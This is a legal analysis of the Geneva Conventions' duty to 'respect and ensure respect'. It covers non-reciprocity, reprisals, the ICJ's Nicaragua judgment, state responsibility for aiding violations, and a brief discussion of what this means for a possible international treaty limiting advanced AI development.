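# Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions: the duty to ensure respect, and whether an AI treaty could adopt it

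## The clause and the treaties it opens

Common Article 1 is the identical first article of the four Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949. These are the central treaties of humanitarian law, which limits what states and armed groups may do in war and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. In the article's single sentence, as printed in the United Nations' *Convention (IV) Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons* (1949), the High Contracting Parties, meaning the states that have joined, "undertake to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances".

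That promise uncontroversially requires a state that joins the Conventions to obey them and to make its own soldiers obey them. Lawyers disagree about whether a state at peace also has any duty when another state breaks them.

### Three parts of one sentence

"To respect" does little more than restate the general rule that a state must keep the treaties it joins. This rule, known as *pacta sunt servanda*, is set out in Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Even without Common Article 1, a state would be in breach if its army shot its prisoners, because other articles forbid it.

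The duty "to ensure respect" is newer and much less clear than the duty to respect. A Geneva Convention of 1929 already obliged states to respect its terms in all circumstances. The words "to ensure respect" came in at a Red Cross conference in Stockholm in 1948, according to *Article 1 Respect for the Convention*, a sceptical guide to the clause from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. "Ensure" plainly means that a state must do more than comply, but the clause doesn't specify whose respect the state has to ensure. Dormann and Serralvo, in a 2014 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, divide the duty into an internal component and an external one.

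The phrase "in all circumstances" makes the duty unconditional. A state cannot set the Conventions aside because its enemy is killing prisoners, or because it believes the enemy started the war. The duty is non-reciprocal, meaning that it binds a state whether or not the other side complies. *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, published on EJIL: Talk!, reports that, according to the latest expert commentary on the Conventions, the phrase covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

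Article 1 addresses the High Contracting Parties, whereas several other articles of the Conventions address the "Parties to the conflict". Every state that has joined therefore makes the promise, including states at peace. Rebel groups do not make it because they cannot join, though they have duties under another article.

### The four Conventions and their Protocols

The first Geneva Convention dates from 1864 and covered only wounded and sick soldiers. Diplomats revised and extended the rules several times, then produced the present four conventions after the Second World War. The table lists each convention's subject and the dates of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s two published commentaries on it.

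| Convention | Whom it protects | Original Commentary | Updated Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wounded and sick soldiers on land | 1952 | 2016 |
| Second | Wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces at sea | 1960 | 2017 |
| Third | Prisoners of war | 1960 | 2020 |
| Fourth | Civilians in war and under occupation | 1958 | 2025 |

The Fourth Convention was new in 1949, since the earlier Geneva Conventions had left out civilians almost entirely. Most of its rules protect people in the hands of an enemy or occupying power whose nationality they do not hold, such as residents of an occupied town or foreigners whom a government interns when war breaks out.

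Every state has now joined all four Geneva Conventions, as EJIL: Talk! notes, so the Conventions have no non-parties. In any given war, though, most states are third states, meaning that the Conventions bind them but they take no part in the war.

Two other articles common to all four Conventions determine when the rules apply. Common Article 2 covers any armed conflict between two or more states that are parties, with or without a declaration of war, even if one side denies that a state of war exists. It also covers the occupation of a party's territory, even if nobody resists.

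Common Article 3 sets a few minimum rules for civil wars. Each side must care for the wounded and treat humanely everyone who takes no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered or fallen ill. The article forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking, humiliating treatment and executions without a proper trial. It binds "each Party to the conflict", which includes rebels as well as the government.

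States later supplemented the Conventions with three Protocols. Protocol I (1977), on international conflicts, opens with the same promise but replaces "the present Convention" with "this Protocol" (ICRC, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). Protocol III (2005), which created an additional emblem alongside the red cross and red crescent, also opens with the clause (reprinted in a schedule to the British *Geneva Conventions Act 1957*). Protocol II (1977), on civil wars, has no such article. The Protocols have fewer members than the Conventions. By April 2010, 169 states had accepted Protocol I and 52 had accepted Protocol III.

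### The ICRC and its Commentaries

Much of the argument about Common Article 1 is with the ICRC, which was founded in 1863 and lobbied for the first Geneva Convention, adopted a year later. The ICRC is independent of governments and works in war zones to protect and assist victims. It says its mission also includes "promoting and strengthening humanitarian law", so it is an advocate for the law as well as an expert on it.

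The ICRC's Commentaries explain the Conventions article by article. The lawyer Jean Pictet edited the original series, which came out between 1952 and 1960. In 2011 the ICRC began rewriting the whole series to reflect six decades of practice, and it finished the volumes on the four Conventions in 2025. Military legal advisers, judges, officials and scholars consult the Commentaries, and the ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith* recommends the newest volume as a substitute for weeks of research.

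Jean-Marie Henckaerts, who heads the update project, explains that it follows the Vienna Convention's method of interpretation. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context, reads them in good faith and in light of the treaty's purpose, and takes account of subsequent practice, meaning what the parties have since done and said in applying the treaty. The results can be undramatic. For example, the Conventions forbid exposing prisoners to "public curiosity", which in 1949 meant printing their pictures in newspapers. The ICRC now takes the phrase to include posting such pictures on social media.

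No Commentary binds a state. States made the treaties, and an interpretation becomes secure when they accept it or a court with authority over them adopts it. The Lieber Institute cautions that Pictet's older Commentary was the private work of its editors, not an official ICRC statement, and that an updated edition gains little by citing its predecessor. That seems right. A Commentary is good evidence where it collects what governments have done, but where it mostly cites earlier Commentaries and sympathetic scholars, it is an argument that a government may reject.

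### The internal duty and the external duty

The internal duty requires a state to secure compliance by its own side. In the *Article 1* (2021) chapter of its Commentary on the Third Convention, the ICRC applies the clause first of all to the state's armed forces, to others who act on its behalf, and to its population as a whole. Suppose a state holds captured enemy soldiers in a camp. It must train the guards in how to treat the prisoners and punish any guard who beats one. It must also protect the prisoners if townspeople gather at the gates to attack them.

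The external duty concerns compliance by other states and by armed groups. Some governments and scholars deny that it is law. For example, suppose state A is at peace and sells rifles to state B, which is at war with state C. A's government learns that B's soldiers are shooting prisoners. Those who accept the external duty hold that A has two obligations. Under the negative duty, A must not encourage or assist the shootings, so it must not send rifles that it expects B to use for more of them. Under the positive duty, A must take steps to make B stop, for instance by protesting or suspending military cooperation.

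Most ordinary treaty duties are only internal, meaning that they concern a state's own compliance. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, writing about the 2016 Commentary, calls the Conventions a system of "collective responsibility" in which states must ensure that other states respect them, even in wars they are not fighting themselves. On the narrow reading, a state may protest another state's violations, but Common Article 1 does not oblige it to.

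### The legal terms

The rifle sale also serves to explain the other legal terms on which the debate turns.

*State responsibility* is the set of general rules for deciding when a state has broken international law and what follows. A state is responsible for what its army, police and ministries do, and if it breaches international law, it must stop and make good the harm. The standard statement of these rules is the set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is itself responsible if it knows the circumstances and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helping state committed it. The Lieber Institute stresses that the helper is responsible for its own help. If state A knowingly supplies the rifles state B uses to kill prisoners, A is responsible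 for supplying them and B remains responsible for the killing.

*Due diligence* requires a state to do what it reasonably can in the circumstances, but not to achieve a particular result. According to Henckaerts, what is reasonable under Common Article 1 depends on the gravity of the violation, the means available to the state, and its influence over those responsible. A, as B's arms supplier, would have to do more than a small country with no ties to B. If A did everything it reasonably could and B still went on shooting prisoners, A would have met its duty.

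*Obligations owed to all parties* (*erga omnes partes*) are treaty duties whose breach any party may complain of, even if it has suffered no harm. Under a typical trade agreement, if B overcharges C's exporters, only C may complain. Henckaerts and the ICRC hold that the Geneva Conventions create obligations owed to all parties because the interests they protect are so basic that every party has a legal interest in their observance. On that view, a distant state D with no citizens in the war may hold B to account for its treatment of the prisoners.

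The Lieber Institute doubts that this can be true of every provision, citing the rule about making tobacco available in prisoners' canteens. More importantly, it points out that an obligation owed to all parties gives D a right to object but does not by itself create a duty to do so. Anyone who thinks that D must act needs another source for that duty, usually the phrase "ensure respect".

The last distinction is between the judgments and advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court. A *judgment* decides a dispute between states that have accepted the Court's authority to hear it, and it binds those states in that case. An *advisory opinion* answers a legal question from the UN General Assembly or another authorised body. It is not itself binding, but governments and other courts tend to give it considerable weight as a statement of what the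 law is. The Court has addressed Common Article 1 in a 1986 judgment in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, and in a 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory.

### Why AI comes into it

Some researchers now propose international agreements to limit AI development, and such an agreement would depend heavily on what countries outside it do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. They conclude that the halt has to extend to all countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused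 without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would probably overtake them in a couple of years.

The danger is legal as well as technical. The Vienna Convention lets states leave a treaty, under strict conditions, after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks that one likely trigger would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. On this reasoning a single non-party could give every party a ground for walking out. (The ground might be shakier than it looks. The rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had read Finke could hardly say that about this one.)

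The Geneva Conventions no longer have this difficulty, because every state has joined them. Some states would probably stay outside an AI agreement at first, and might do so for years. Its drafters would have to decide what each party owes the others when one of them cheats, and when a non-party builds systems that the treaty forbids.

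## "In all circumstances": why the duty does not depend on the enemy's conduct

The words "in all circumstances" entered the Geneva Conventions in 1929, twenty years before "ensure respect". They were part of an effort to remove an older rule that could make a whole treaty stop applying in the middle of a war.

### The general participation clause

Lawyers call that older rule the general participation clause, or *si omnes* clause (Latin for "if all"). Under the version in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, the rules applied only between states that had joined, and only if every state fighting in the war had joined. If nine parties to the treaty were at war and a tenth state that had never joined entered on one side, the treaty would stop binding the nine, even towards one another, and prisoners they had already captured would lose its protection.

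Frits Kalshoven, in *The Undertaking to Respect and Ensure Respect in All Circumstances* (1999), traces the clause through the Hague Convention of 1899, the Geneva Convention of 1906 and the Hague Convention of 1907. The original Geneva Convention of 1864 did not address the point. He notes that the parties to these treaties did not act on the clause in the First World War, so its main drawback was the constant risk that some government would act on it.

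At the 1929 conference, the ICRC proposed a text that bound the parties "in case of war" between two or more of them and released them only towards an enemy that had not joined. Another draft required them to respect the Convention in all circumstances, also with an exception for non-parties. The drafters then moved the exception to a separate paragraph. According to the ICRC's *احترام الاتفاقية* ("Respect for the Convention"), the Arabic text of its 2016 commentary on the article, this change gave the duty to respect the Convention in all circumstances an independent meaning. The duty appears in identical words at the start of Article 25 of the 1929 Wounded and Sick Convention and Article 82 of the 1929 Prisoners of War Convention.

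In 1949 states moved the phrase from near the end of the treaties, among the provisions on carrying them out, to the first article. Dörmann and Serralvo, who read the clause broadly, take the move as a sign of how seriously the drafters meant it. They may be right, but an article's place in a treaty is weak evidence of what it requires.

The ICRC's lawyers were also trying to remove reciprocity from other parts of the drafts. Kalshoven quotes an August 1947 note in which Claude Pilloud, the head of the legal division, complained that the experts' formula for civil wars implied reciprocity, which his division wanted to eliminate as far as possible.

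### What the phrase covers

The phrase carries three meanings, and only one of them concerns an enemy who breaks the rules.

One is about time, because States have work to do under the Conventions before any war starts, such as teaching the rules to soldiers and passing laws to punish offenders. In 1929 the Chinese delegate worried that the words "in case of war" would let States neglect their peacetime duties, and speakers at the conference answered that the general duty covered those as well. In his 1930 commentary, which the ICRC quotes, Paul Des Gouttes likewise explains that the phrase means the Convention applies in peace as well as in war, so far as a given provision fits either.

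"In all circumstances" also means that the duty applies regardless of who started the war. International law has separate rules on when a state may use force and how it must fight, and the phrase keeps the two apart. A state that has been unlawfully invaded must still care for the invader's wounded, and the invader must care for the defender's, even if it claims its cause is just. Without this separation the Conventions would be close to useless, because nearly every government at war claims to be the victim.

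The remaining meaning is non-reciprocity, so a party must respect the Conventions even if its enemy violates them. A serious breach by one party to a treaty can usually entitle the others to suspend it, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties.

There is unusually wide agreement that the duty does not depend on the enemy's conduct. Dörmann and Serralvo report that commentators unanimously read the 1929 articles as non-reciprocal. Schmitt and Watts (2020), in *Common Article 1 and the Duty to "Ensure Respect"*, deny that Common Article 1 gives states outside a war any duty to make the belligerents comply, but they accept that a belligerent must respect the Conventions even when its enemy does not. The Lieber Institute is more reserved, and objects that the ICRC supports its reading with a Vienna Convention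 rule adopted twenty years after the Geneva Conventions.

### Promises made before the world

The best-known statement of non-reciprocity, which the ICRC still quotes, is in Jean Pictet's 1952 Commentary on the First Convention. Pictet described the Convention as "a series of unilateral engagements solemnly contracted before the world", with the other parties representing the world. An ordinary contract, by contrast, binds each side only so far as the other keeps its part. On Pictet's view, if 190 states promise to spare their prisoners, they have made 190 separate promises, and each state remains bound by its own even if another state breaks its promise.

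The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, had to apply the idea in January 2000. It was trying Zoran Kupreškić and other Bosnian Croats over a 1993 attack on the Muslim inhabitants of Ahmići, a village in Bosnia's Lašva Valley. The defence suggested that Muslims had been attacking Croats in the same way, an argument lawyers call *tu quoque* ("you too").

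In *The Applicable Law*, the part of the ICTY's Kupreškić judgment that sets out the legal rules, the judges rejected the defence on two grounds. Courts had universally refused it in the war crimes trials after the Second World War, and it rested on a mistaken picture of humanitarian law as a narrow exchange between two sides. The judges reasoned that states can sensibly make a trade concession depend on getting one in return because trade treaties serve the interests of states, whereas humanitarian rules exist mainly for the benefit of individuals. They also cited Kant's view that one ought to fulfil an obligation whether or not others do.

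They found this idea already present in Common Article 1. They quoted only the undertaking to respect the Convention in all circumstances and left out the words "and to ensure respect for", an omission that matters for the later argument. Refuting *tu quoque* did not require those disputed words.

*Reciprocity*, a digest by the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work, records two later appeal judgments that follow this ruling. In 2008 Milan Martić argued that he had been responding to Croatian persecution of Serbs, and in 2009 Dragomir Milošević argued that a bombing was a lawful answer to attacks by the Bosnian army. The Appeals Chamber rejected both arguments because reciprocity cannot justify a serious violation. These cases concerned the guilt of individuals rather than the duties of states, but it would be odd if a government could lawfully order an act in retaliation while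 the officer who carried it out could not use retaliation as a defence.

The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law extends the same principle from the Geneva Conventions to humanitarian law as a whole. Customary law arises from states' general practice and their belief that the law requires it, and it can bind states that never joined the relevant treaty. Under Rule 140 in the study's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, the obligation to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law does not depend on reciprocity. The rule repeats the phrase "ensure respect" without specifying whose respect a state must ensure, so a government can accept Rule 140 and still reject the external duty.

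### If the enemy mistreats its prisoners

Suppose states A and B are at war and each holds a thousand of the other's soldiers. B learns that A is starving and beating its captives.

B must go on treating A's soldiers exactly as before. It has to feed them, give them medical care and punish any guard who takes revenge on them. It may not halve their rations until A improves, even if that would probably work, because the Third Convention bans reprisals against prisoners of war. (A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act by which one belligerent tries to force the other back into compliance.)

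B cannot escape these duties by leaving the Conventions either. A state may denounce them, but a denunciation made during a war takes effect only after peace is made and the prisoners have gone home. Henckaerts adds that A and B may not agree to lower the standard of treatment, and that the prisoners may not sign away their own rights.

B still has lawful responses under humanitarian law, the general law of state responsibility and the United Nations Charter, according to the ICRC's casebook. Under humanitarian law, B can protest, ask for a formal enquiry and prosecute any of A's guards or commanders whom it captures. Under the law of state responsibility, it can demand that A stop and pay compensation. It can also take countermeasures, such as suspending an aviation agreement with A, so long as these do not involve force or affect humanitarian protections. Under the Charter, B can take the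 matter to the Security Council. It can also keep fighting within the rules.

None of this is certain to help the prisoners in A's camps. The ICRC explains that a belligerent is in an especially weak position here because the most extreme traditional response to a breach of international law was force, which B is already using. B could only add force that itself violates humanitarian law.

The law still tolerates a little of that. The phrase "in all circumstances" does not seem to forbid reprisals beyond those that the Conventions specifically ban, as the ICRC concedes in a passage that the Lieber Institute quotes. Rymarczyk (2025) notes that Rule 145 of the customary law study accepts some reprisals under strict conditions. The ICTY spelled out several:

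- B must first give a warning and find that it has failed.
- The decision must come from the highest political or military level, so a local commander cannot make it.
- The reprisal must be proportionate to A's violation, respect elementary considerations of humanity and end as soon as the violation ends.

In practice, this leaves B few options. The US Army's 1956 manual and a 1974 Dutch soldiers' handbook allowed only the use of otherwise prohibited weapons against enemy armed forces, and other treaties now ban some of those weapons absolutely.

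Reprisals against civilians in combat zones are more contentious. Protocol I forbids them, and the ICTY held that customary law also forbids them for states that have not joined the Protocol. But the tribunal admitted that no consistent body of state practice supported this rule, and it relied heavily on the "demands of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. That is a weak basis for binding a state that has refused the treaty rule. According to the tribunal, Britain in 1998 was still keeping open the possibility of such reprisals.

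### What remains of reciprocity

Besides these few reprisals, reciprocity still matters in the rules on when a treaty applies. According to the ICRC, it can affect whether a humanitarian treaty applies between two states, but once the treaty applies, each state must respect it even if the other does not.

Suppose a state N, which has never joined the Conventions, enters the war between A and B. Under Common Article 2, A and B remain bound towards each other, whereas the general participation clause would have released them. They are bound towards N only if N "accepts and applies" the Conventions' provisions, so N's own behaviour does matter there. The 1929 Conventions did not apply at all between a party and an enemy that had not joined. Kalshoven points out that even this rule was progress at the time, because it was the means of getting rid of the general participation clause.

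Every state is now party to the Geneva Conventions, so this part of Common Article 2 has almost no practical effect. A similar rule in Protocol I still matters because some states have not joined the Protocol.

Reciprocity also remains a motive for compliance. An army that wants its own captured soldiers back alive has good reason to keep its prisoners alive, and the ICRC accepts that fear of reprisals may contribute to compliance. The Conventions ban most reprisals to protect people who have done nothing wrong, which removes some of that deterrence. States can accept this partly because feeding prisoners takes little away from their military strength. A limit on weapons, or probably on AI, would take away more. In 2000 the ICTY thought, optimistically, that war crimes trials were beginning to supply the missing deterrent.

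### From two enemies to every party

If B may not retaliate, somebody else may have to put pressure on A, which is the practical link between non-reciprocity and the idea that other states should be involved. There is also a legal link, but it is easy to overstate.

If A's promise to treat prisoners humanely is not its half of a bargain with B, then A must owe it to someone besides B. For Pictet, that was the world, represented by the other parties. The ICTY likewise held that these obligations are owed to the international community as a whole, and that every member has a "legal interest" in seeing them observed. It borrowed this from the International Court of Justice, which had said the same of basic human rights in the *Barcelona Traction* case. According to a 2003 appeal ruling in the IRMCT's digest, states have also come to see a common interest in certain minimum standards in civil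 wars, where there may be no second state to reciprocate.

Because the duty is owed to all parties, a distant state D is entitled to object to what A is doing, but this does not oblige it to. The ICTY wrote only of a "legal entitlement to demand respect". Non-reciprocity means that B must respect the Conventions even when A violates them, but it doesn't determine what D must do, because D is not fighting A and is not asking to be released from any obligation.

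The 1929 Conventions make this easier to see, since they were non-reciprocal but did not contain the words "ensure respect". Even Dörmann and Serralvo, who are convinced that D has a duty, treat it as new in 1949. They also argue that, since the ICRC's 1948 draft dealt with non-reciprocity in different words, "ensure respect" must have added something further, namely a duty to secure respect everywhere. Schmitt and Watts agree that the words added something, but think it was only a duty to secure compliance by a state's own population.

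Both sides of the debate over the external duty can agree completely about non-reciprocity. Hill-Cawthorne (2023), in *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions and the Method of Treaty Interpretation*, believes that the external duty exists but concedes that "ensure respect" can reasonably be read either way. He bases his case mainly on what states have done since 1949.

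## The duty not to encourage or assist violations: the Nicaragua judgment

The negative duty is the narrower and better-supported part of the external duty. Much of its authority comes from *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice's judgment against the United States over its backing of a rebel army.

### The contras and the manual

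In July 1979 the Sandinista movement overthrew Nicaragua's president, Anastasio Somoza. The United States at first gave the new government economic aid, but suspended it in January 1981 and ended it that April because of reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. Meanwhile, opponents of the Sandinistas, including former members of Somoza's National Guard, had taken up arms. These rebels, known as the contras, formed two main groups, one along the Honduran border and the other along the Costa Rican border. The United States funded, trained and armed them, at first in secret, but by 1983 Congress was openly voting money for them.

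Nicaragua accused the contras of murder, torture, rape, kidnapping and the killing of prisoners, and it sued the United States in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no authority to hear the case. The Court rejected that argument in November 1984, and the United States took no further part. Only Nicaragua appeared when the Court heard the main arguments in September 1985.

The part of the case relevant to Common Article 1 concerns a manual called *Operaciones sicológicas en guerra de guerrillas* ("Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare"), which the CIA supplied in 1983 to the FDN, the contra group on the Honduran border. Most of it was advice on winning over the population, including advice to avoid indiscriminate violence. But it also covered the possibility that the rebels might have to shoot a civilian who tried to leave a town. It advised them to "neutralize"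 selected judges, police and security officials in front of the local people, who were to be gathered to watch and join in the accusations. Other passages suggested hiring professional criminals for unspecified "jobs" and steering demonstrators into a clash with the authorities so that someone would be killed and become a martyr.

Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, testified that he had the pages containing two of these passages torn out and replaced before about 2,000 copies of the manual went to FDN members. The congressional intelligence committee that investigated blamed negligence. It found that almost nobody at the CIA except the manual's author had paid the manual much attention, and that most officials learned of it from the news.

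(Nicaragua also produced a second booklet, an illustrated guide to sabotage. The Court disregarded it because only newspaper reports connected it to the CIA.)

### The contras' acts and the United States' own

Nicaragua mainly argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real independence, and that their crimes were therefore legally acts of the United States. If the Court had agreed, it would have had no reason to discuss whether the United States had encouraged those crimes, because they would have been its own.

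The judges accepted much of Nicaragua's factual case, including that, for at least one period, the contras could not have carried out their most significant operations without American support. But they held that even a decisive role in financing, training and equipping a rebel force, choosing its targets and planning its operations does not make the sponsor legally responsible for the force's crimes. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations took place. The contras could have committed these crimes without American control, so the claim failed.

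The Court then turned to the United States' own conduct. This spared it the difficult task of determining whether the contras had committed the atrocities. It needed to determine only whether American officials knew of the allegations when they issued the manual.

### General principles in place of treaties

A United States reservation also limited the law the judges could apply. When the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, it excluded disputes arising under multilateral treaties unless every treaty party that the decision would affect was also a party to the case, or the United States specially agreed. The judges held by eleven votes to four that they had to apply this reservation, so they could not rule on breaches of the United Nations Charter and relied on customary law instead.

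*Nicaragua v. United States of America*, the ICRC's set of extracts for teaching, explains that the reservation prevented the Court from applying multilateral treaties. But the Court expressly left open whether the reservation would have excluded the Geneva Conventions, which Nicaragua had not invoked. It held that it did not need to decide this because it could judge the American conduct by "fundamental general principles of humanitarian law", which the Conventions partly express and partly develop.

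The Court gave two reasons for thinking that such principles exist. First, the Conventions provide that a state which denounces them remains bound by the principles of the law of nations, the laws of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. Second, the Court had relied on "elementary considerations of humanity" in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, and in *Nicaragua* it took the view that the rules of Common Article 3 reflect those considerations.

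In paragraph 220, the Court applied this reasoning to Common Article 1. It held that the United States had an obligation to respect the Conventions and even to ensure respect for them in all circumstances, because that obligation comes from the general principles as well as from the treaties. The one consequence it drew was that the United States must not encourage people or groups fighting in Nicaragua to violate Common Article 3.

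The Court settled a great deal in one paragraph. Judge Roberto Ago, who had earlier led the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility, voted for the finding on the manual but objected to the reasoning. In a separate opinion, reprinted by the ICRC, he wrote that he was "most reluctant to be persuaded" that the Conventions broadly match principles already present in customary law. His doubt applies especially to "ensure respect", which was new in 1949. States might have come to accept it as customary law by 1986, but the Court gave no examples when it asserted that they had accepted the ban on encouragement.

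### What counted as encouragement

The Court then applied this rule to the manual. It found that the advice on "neutralizing" judges and officials contradicted Common Article 3's ban on executions without a proper trial, and probably also its ban on murder.

The judges thought the lawfulness of such advice depended partly on whether the people receiving it were likely, or could be foreseen, to commit the acts it encouraged. The CIA's defence that it had produced the manual to moderate the contras' behaviour helped Nicaragua, because it meant that those responsible knew at least of the allegations against the contras. They could therefore foresee that the contras might act on the manual's advice about killing judges. The Court concluded that the manual was an encouragement "likely to be effective".

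The Court found, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States, by producing the manual and giving it to the contras, had encouraged them to commit acts contrary to general principles of humanitarian law. In the same clause, it found no basis for attributing any such acts to the United States. Only Judge Shigeru Oda of Japan voted against. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, voted against the findings that his country had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua and used force against it, but with the majority on the manual.

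### How far the judgment goes

The judgment establishes that a state involved in a conflict may not encourage fighters to violate the basic humanitarian rules. It does not establish any duty for uninvolved states, and the Court was not asked whether they had to do something about the contras. The United States was sponsoring the contras and also using force against Nicaragua itself, including by mining its harbours, so the Court judged its actions against Nicaragua by the law of international conflicts.

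Supporters of the external duty sometimes cite the judgment for more than it held. Henckaerts, for example, lists it among the rulings that reaffirm Pictet's view that other states must try to bring a violator back to respecting the Conventions. The judges did not mention this positive duty.

The Court condemned the supply of weapons, money and training under the rules against intervention and the use of force. It did not hold that this support also breached the duty to ensure respect. The ICRC added the ban on aiding or assisting violations. Henckaerts explains that its 2016 Commentary builds on the *Nicaragua* judgment and also draws on Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles. The extension seems reasonable, since it would be strange if a state could not give rebels a pamphlet recommending an execution but could give them the rifle to carry it out. Still, *Nicaragua* supports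 the ban on assistance only by inference.

The case is also difficult for sceptics such as Schmitt and Watts, who confine "ensure respect" to people under a state's control during an international armed conflict. The contras were not under effective American control, and their war with the Nicaraguan government was a civil war, yet the Court found that the United States had a duty concerning them. A sceptic can answer that the Court was applying general principles, not interpreting the treaty. That answer preserves the narrow reading of Common Article 1, but the United States would still have much the same obligation under those principles.

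### The negative duty and Article 16

The ICRC kept the negative duty in its October 2025 Commentary on the Fourth Convention, according to EJIL: Talk!. The duty partly overlaps with Article 16, the general rule on helping another state to commit a wrongful act. Article 16 is broader in one respect, because it covers help with breaches of any kind, such as a breach of a trade agreement that binds both states. But Hill-Cawthorne, in *GCIII Commentary*, finds that the ICRC's version of Common Article 1 would reach further than Article 16 in several respects.

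What the helping state must know or intend is the hardest element to define. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility requires "knowledge of the circumstances" of the wrongful act. The Commission's own commentary is stricter, and requires that the helping state intended its aid to facilitate the wrongful conduct. Under the ICRC's reading of Common Article 1, a state breaches its duty if it gives support knowing that the recipient will use it for violations, whatever the state intended.

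Hill-Cawthorne doubts that this difference would often decide a case. If a government is nearly certain that its help will lead to a war crime and gives it anyway, a court may treat the result as intended. Judges would also usually have to infer from the circumstances what the government knew.

The gap is wider in another passage of the ICRC's 2016 Commentary, on multinational operations. The ICRC says a state must opt out of an operation if it expects, from the facts or from "knowledge of past patterns", that the operation may violate the Conventions. This threshold is far below near-certainty that a violation will occur. Henckaerts traces the test to ideas in the Nicaragua judgment and recommends that legal advisers err on the side of caution when in doubt.

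The borrowing is open to question. The Court asked what was likely or foreseeable in order to decide whether a text recommending murder was unlawful encouragement. Military assistance is different because allies exchange fuel, maps and intelligence every day for lawful purposes, so a low threshold of suspicion would cover far more of what they do.

Another difference is that encouragement alone breaches the negative duty under Common Article 1, whereas Article 16 requires actual aid or assistance. The International Law Commission deliberately left incitement out of Article 16. International lawyers commonly hold that, under the general rules of state responsibility, a state may encourage another's breach without itself breaking the law, unless it also does something that materially contributes to the breach. The Court similarly remarked in 1986 that the rules on responsibility for another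 state's acts probably do not cover incitement.

Hill-Cawthorne would go further than the Court and drop the requirement that the encouragement be likely to work. He reasons that anyone who encourages a violation necessarily intends to do so, and that this is culpable enough. His argument is convincing when a minister urges an ally to shoot its prisoners. It fits the CIA manual less well, because the congressional committee found negligence up the chain of command and the agency claimed to want better behaviour. In such a case, asking what officials could foresee is a sensible way to distinguish a culpable state from a careless one.

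The ICRC's negative duty differs most from Article 16 in practice when a state helps an armed group. Article 16 is generally read to cover only help from one state to another, so it doesn't apply to a state that helps rebels commit war crimes. The ICRC's negative duty covers help to both states and armed groups. Without it, the victims would usually have to show that the rebels' crimes were legally the sponsor's own. Nicaragua failed to show this, even though the rebels depended heavily on their sponsor and the evidence included a CIA manual and a congressional report.

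### An intelligence-sharing example

Suppose state B is at war with state C, and state A, which is at peace, tells B where C's officers are staying so that B can capture them. A then learns that in four of the last twenty raids B's soldiers shot officers who had surrendered. A disapproves and wants the officers alive, but it sends the next location anyway, and B's soldiers shoot another prisoner.

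The table gives the likely result in this case and three variations. The last column follows the ICRC's reading of Common Article 1, including its test of past patterns.

| What A does | Article 16 | Common Article 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends B a location, knowing of the four earlier shootings | Probably no breach, because A neither intended the shooting nor was nearly certain of it | Probably a breach, because the earlier shootings gave A reason to expect another |
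| Sends B a location after B has announced that it will shoot the officer | Breach, since a court could infer intent from near-certain knowledge | Breach |
| Sends a location to a rebel group that has announced the same thing | No breach, because the recipient is not a state | Breach |
| Sends no location but urges B to take no prisoners | No breach, because encouragement alone is not assistance | Breach, at least if B is likely to follow the advice |

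The first row is the most open to dispute. The ICRC wrote its test of past patterns for multinational operations, and A could object that sending a location does not make it a participant in B's raid. A could also point out that sixteen of the twenty raids ended lawfully. The third row matters more for choosing between the two rules, because A's knowledge is beyond doubt there and Article 16 still does not apply.

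### The United States' reply

In April 2016, the month after the ICRC released its new Commentary, State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan rejected the expansive reading of Common Article 1 in a speech titled *International Law, Legal Diplomacy, and the Counter-ISIL Campaign*. He said the United States promoted compliance among its military partners, but as a matter of policy. To decide whether its assistance and joint operations were lawful, it would look to the law of state responsibility and to its partners' own compliance with the law of war. Hill-Cawthorne reports that other states that reject the external duty also argue that the general rules already determine when they are responsible for what others do.

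There is a reasonable case for this position when the partner is a government. A state that knowingly helps an ally murder prisoners is probably responsible under Article 16 already, so a second rule would mainly add cases where the state's knowledge is in doubt. If suspicion alone made help unlawful, cautious governments might leave coalitions in which they had been restraining less careful partners.

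The argument is weaker for armed groups. The campaign Egan was discussing was fought partly through Syrian armed groups, and on the usual view Article 16 does not cover aid to them. Rules like Article 16 would not have covered the CIA manual either, both because the contras were not a state and because the manual was encouragement rather than assistance. A government that relies on those rules alone has to accept this gap or find another prohibition to fill it.

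### Whether the duty reaches civil wars

The Court came close to answering this for the negative duty in 1986. It classified the fighting between the contras and the Nicaraguan government as a non-international conflict and held that the United States must not encourage violations in it. But the Court relied on general principles, which leaves some room for argument about the treaty clause itself.

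The wording of Common Article 1 supports applying it to civil wars. States promise to ensure respect for "the present Convention", and each Convention contains Common Article 3, which is about civil wars. Hill-Cawthorne also quotes the head of the ICRC's Commentary project, who maintains that current practice shows more clearly than before that the obligation extends to both international and civil wars.

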